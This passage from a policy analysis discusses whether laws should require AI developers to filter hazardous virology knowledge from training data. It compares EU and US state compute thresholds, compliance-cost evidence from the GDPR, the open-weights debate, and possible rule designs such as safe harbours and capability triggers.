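| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect animals, plants or other eukaryotes |
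| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection |
| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural forms |

Level 0 would have no restrictions, and each higher level would have stricter controls. These could include vetting users, logging who downloads what, and limiting how much anyone can download at once. For especially sensitive data, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users run their programs on the data and take away only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already does this with health records.

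Keeping hazardous data off the public web would move much of the cost from developers, who would no longer have to filter it out, to data repositories. The repositories would have to classify each new dataset, check applicants, keep records and watch for suspicious use. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues note that institutions often resist audit logs because of the administrative work, and that some advanced protections need hardware that few academics have. They want governments to invest in secure environments for the data.

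They also suggest that such rules could help open-source development. If misusers can't get the data to fine-tune a model, there is less reason to worry about publishing its weights. Small developers would be better off with these rules than with a removal requirement, because someone else would pay to protect their models.

The benefit would come slowly, though, because the proposal applies to new data. The viral sequences used to restore the filtered protein model for under $80 are already public and would remain so. The levels also cover biological measurements, not prose, so a company training a chatbot would still have to decide what to do about virology papers and textbooks.

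The classification may also be wrong. It assumes that a model needs laboratory data on what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to gain the most worrying abilities. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that several existing models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models can predict more dangerous properties this way, restricting the laboratory data would achieve less, and the levels would need revising.

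*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a practical objection to the proposed controls. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks others were studying how it entered human cells. The proposal might have placed much of that later work in level 3 or 4. It would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January nobody knew a pandemic had begun, and a panel of experts might have taken weeks to decide. The post nevertheless praises the proposal and recommends adding a fast exception.

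Small developers of biological models could find the arrangement as restrictive as a removal requirement. A group designing vaccines could apply to train on restricted data, but Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would bar it from taking the weights of a model trained on high-hazard material out of the secure system. The group could use the model there but not publish it. The *Science* proposal asks governments not to exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions. Whether those researchers are excluded would depend on who pays for computing inside the secure systems, since a large company could afford to train there and a university group might not.

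## Laws and compliance-cost studies: whether a requirement would keep small developers out

None of the main laws on powerful AI models requires developers to remove hazardous knowledge. The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophic misuse and explain how they reduce it, but let them choose the method. EleutherAI's models fall far below the thresholds in all four laws. Judging how a removal requirement would affect small developers requires looking at how these laws set their thresholds and how earlier regulation affected small firms.

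### What the four laws require

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. GovAI explains that providers of these models must assess and mitigate biological risks, and that a voluntary Code of Practice specifies how signatories can do so. The Code lists filtering training data as one example of a mitigation, alongside monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, so providers may filter but don't have to. GovAI recommends that providers tie each capability threshold to a named response, which would make the duty more specific without requiring them to remove hazardous knowledge.

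California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply mitigations and use outside testers. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't name a specific mitigation for biological risk.

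SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes information a model gives out if it is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out were public web pages and papers, so a model that only repeated them would pose no catastrophic risk under this definition, though one that combined them into expert guidance on a weapon might. A removal requirement would go well beyond SB 53's definition because it would apply to the published facts themselves.

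New York and Illinois followed California. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, gives transparency as its purpose. Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is modelled largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois law adds yearly audits by independent third parties, starting in January 2028 at the earliest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An early draft of California's bill also included audits, but a California State Assembly analysis says they would not have started until 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

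| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Main duties above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOPs | None | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | $500 million | Publish and follow a risk framework, summarise assessments, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOPs | $500 million | Much the same, plus payments towards oversight |
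| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | $500 million | Much the same, plus payments and yearly independent audits |

### Where a small developer stands

The 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs to train, about 320 times less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 3,200 times less than the American threshold of 10²⁶. At the GPU speed and price assumed for that model, a developer would have to spend about $20 million on GPU time to reach the EU threshold and about $200 million to reach the American one.

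The EU's lower tier of duties applies to all general-purpose models and includes keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOPs of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, and the *Deep Ignorance* model used about a third of that. Developers who publish a model under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that openly licensed models with systemic risk still need evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

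California has no comparable exemption for open models. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so it covers publishing the weights. But a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that managed to train a 10²⁶-FLOP model would have fairly light duties. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, which it could do in a model card.

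New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have applied to smaller developers. It covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final version assigns the fullest duties based on developers' revenue. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

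### When an adapter becomes a provider

Under the EU framework, someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes its legal provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This is normally the case, under the Commission's guidelines, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. To reach a third, an adapter would have to train the *Deep Ignorance* model on about 180 billion tokens, 600 times the 300 million in the earlier example. Heavy distillation, the most durable established form of unlearning, could exceed that threshold. It needs 20% to 35% of the pretraining text, which comes to between 27% and 47% of the original compute if the teacher model's computation also counts. An adapter who used it to remove hazardous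 knowledge from a large model could therefore take on a provider's duties, while one who did nothing would not.

American law is more lenient. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. California counts fine-tuning towards a model's compute total, but a person becomes a frontier developer only by using enough compute to meet the threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded 10²⁶-FLOP model for a week doesn't appear to be a frontier developer.

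### Small models that are no longer weak

These thresholds protect small developers on the assumption that a model trained on little compute can't do much harm, which is already becoming harder to defend. Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.8% on WMDP-Bio, only about four points below the much larger Kimi K3. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a quarter of the EU's threshold and 2.4% of the American one.

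Low compute thresholds can also exempt large companies' models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs if the GPUs ran at the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run. One of the world's most downloaded open models may therefore fall below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, depending on what other compute OpenAI has to count. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to decide this for each model.

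California's law also excludes specialist biological models, whatever their size, because it covers only models that are trained on broad data and designed for general output. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOPs for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 3-billion-parameter protein model from the filtering experiments would have been below that threshold anyway, since its training took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

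In SB 53, California's legislature declared that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may call for further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

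A fixed threshold also covers more models as compute gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOPs by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. Lowering the threshold to include capable small models would cover more models sooner and bring in small developers. If the threshold stays high, it will miss some of the models that a removal requirement would most need to cover.

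### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

Economists' estimates of what the AI Act will cost mostly cover its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices, rather than the costs to developers of language models. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) prepared the best-known figures for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. They broke each legal requirement into tasks, estimated the hours for each task and multiplied by wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put compliance at about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the development cost.

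They separately estimated the cost of a quality management system, the written procedures and records a firm uses to show that it follows the rules. A firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Benjamin Mueller (2021) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, used these numbers in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* He calculated that a firm with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit.

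Laurer, Renda and Yeung, three members of the original team, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% is a maximum for firms that do none of the required work already. They added that many firms already have a quality management system and that most AI systems are not high-risk. Their reply is convincing against Mueller's estimate for the whole economy, but less so for the three-person start-up in his example, which is the kind of firm that has no quality management system. The same €400,000 would be 0.004% of sales for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

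These are all forecasts from before the law took effect, and nobody in the dispute measured what firms paid. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018 and provides better evidence of how regulation affected competition.

### What happened after the GDPR

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They tended to keep the largest vendors and drop the small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, though an effect persisted in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most.

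Small vendors lost business here partly because customers had to choose which vendors to trust with personal data, and chose famous ones. Compliance costs were not the only reason. Similarly, a hospital that needed a compliant base AI model might choose one from a large company over one from a university group, even if both had passed the same test.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) shows the effect on small producers more clearly. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Android store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store because of the GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users. Most open models also have few users, and a hobbyist who has to test and document an old model may well delete it instead.

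In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) used company accounts to compare firms with more and less exposure to European customers, before and after the GDPR. Exposed firms lost 8% of their profits on average. Small technology companies lost almost twice that, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

The studies support the worry about barriers to entry. But the GDPR applied to almost any organisation that handled Europeans' personal data, even a small one, whereas the AI laws exempt nearly everyone. The studies are therefore good evidence about a removal requirement with no size or capability threshold, but much weaker evidence about one written like SB 53.

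### One-off work and continuing duties

Removing hazardous knowledge involves less recurring work than privacy compliance. For as long as it operates, a firm covered by the GDPR has to answer requests from the public, record what it does with data and review each new supplier. A developer only has to filter each corpus once, and running a shared filter over a corpus the size of EleutherAI's costs at most $11,500.

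The legal duties around the filter could easily cost more than the filtering itself. At the EU study's figure, maintaining a quality management system would cost about six times as much each year as that filtering run, and more than the $62,500 of GPU time for training the model. A removal requirement that included yearly audits, which Illinois requires of large developers, would be a lot like the GDPR for a small firm. The GDPR would be a poor comparison for a requirement limited to a filter, a published description of it and a $170 fine-tuning test.

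Uncertainty about the rules also costs money, and firms without lawyers probably suffer most from it. Part of the GDPR's effect may have come from websites dropping vendors before anyone knew how regulators would enforce it. "Hazardous knowledge" is at least as vague as "personal data". A developer that can't tell whether a paper on viral vectors counts may remove too much, pay for advice or decide not to release its model.

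### The dispute over open weights

The political argument is mostly about whether to restrict open models at all, rather than what to remove from them. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well, technology companies published a letter urging the US government not to ban open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories on the first day. CBS News later counted more than 70, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

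Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. It argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also ask policymakers to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to avoid "premature restrictions". EleutherAI, which has done much to show that filtering is possible, signed the letter and so also opposes early restrictions on open models.

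The letter's safety argument is based on cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws, and doesn't discuss biology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, addressed biology in his reply. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He argued that testing should settle such questions before release.

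Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied critics' accusations that his company, which sells access to closed models, wanted to shut out competition. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption would spare most small developers from testing, but it has the same weakness as the compute thresholds if small models become dangerous.

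A rule can be sensible and still help the company that proposes it, so suspicion about the company's motives is weak evidence against the rule. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but also warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. It wants regulators to consider a model's capability and risk, not just its openness.

The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, objected to New York's original bill, arguing that a developer could not assess and mitigate every risk from every smaller model distilled from its own. It predicted that the bill would narrow the market to a few proprietary models. The final law no longer bases its fullest duties on compute cost, which weakens that prediction. But the objection would apply fully to a removal requirement that held the original developer responsible for knowledge that others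 later added to its model.

Some open-weight developers accept more testing. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had four outside organisations test its Inkling models, including versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It published the weights after concluding that they added no material risk beyond that of models people could already download. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that much hazardous biology depends on specific findings in particular documents, so a developer might be able to filter it out of the training data. But the paper calls this an open research question, because a capable model might work out what the filter had removed. This uncertainty is a reason to fund the research before making removal compulsory.

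Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety group, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.AI, the Chinese developer that publishes the GLM models. They propose the most demanding checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and standard tests for those that match them. Models well below the frontier would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. They also caution that many small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable, which counts against their own proposal for lighter checks on weaker models.

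### Four ways to write the rule

A legislator who wanted hazardous knowledge removed could divide the work in several ways, or combine them. None of the parties above has proposed a complete removal requirement, so the last column gives the nearest proposal or precedent.

| Design | Who pays | Gap it leaves | Nearest proposal or precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on base-model developers only | Whoever pretrains the model | Adapters can add the knowledge back | New York's exclusion of firms that build on others' models |
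| Capability trigger | Everyone near the line pays for a screening test, and developers above it pay for removal | Developers learn the result after training | Anthropic, and Concordia AI with Z.AI, for testing |
| Safe harbour for an approved filter or dataset | The filter's maker, with a small running cost for users | A compliant model may still have the knowledge | California's treatment of equivalent federal rules |
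| Public funding of filters and tests | Taxpayers, or large developers through a levy | Nobody has to use them | The July letter, for shared datasets and tools |

A duty on base-model developers puts the work where it costs least and lasts longest. Developers who adapt those models would pay nothing directly, and ordinary fine-tuning would not undo the safeguard. But they would have fewer models to choose from, and those models could lack useful biology knowledge that they have no way to restore. The rule would also fall as heavily on EleutherAI as on OpenAI unless it included a threshold. It would not cover an adapter who trained a filtered model on virology papers and published the result, so the law would at least have to prohibit that.

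A capability trigger deals better with small but strong models, because it depends on what a model can do and not on how much it cost. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights. However, a developer has to filter before pretraining and can test only afterwards. A small team might spend its whole budget on an unfiltered model, find that it scores above the threshold, and be unable to afford to comply. Large companies can predict a model's ability from smaller trial runs, but a small team often can't afford them. Cautious teams would filter in case their model scored above the threshold, so the trigger would impose some cost even on developers who end up below it.

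A safe harbour is a legal guarantee that someone who takes a specified step has complied. It would remove most of the uncertainty and nearly all of the expert labour, which makes it the most attractive design for a small developer that pretrains. California already has a similar rule for incident reporting. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting standard, and a developer that meets the standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. A safe harbour for filters would require an agency to approve at least one filter and keep it current.

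The guarantee would depend on following the procedure, so a developer could use the approved filter, add a private collection of papers that undid its effect, and still be compliant. Requiring the cheap fine-tuning test as well would close much of that loophole. To avoid imposing a single official filter, the agency could approve several and let developers qualify in other ways.

Public funding suits costs that don't depend on model size. New labels, two months of an engineer's time to build the filter and one expert red-team exercise would come to roughly $513,000, assuming the labels cost as much as the WMDP project. That is about half the maximum fine for a first violation in New York or Illinois. Both states' laws, which take effect in January 2027, provide for payments from large developers towards oversight, and a legislature could direct some of that money to filters and tests. Thinking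 Machines plans to fund outside safety research through grants, but a company can end such a programme at any time.

Developers can turn down funding, so it keeps nobody out of the market, but it also can't make anyone filter out hazardous knowledge. A firm that sells virology expertise would lose its product by filtering, and no subsidy would replace that product, so only a binding rule would make the firm filter.
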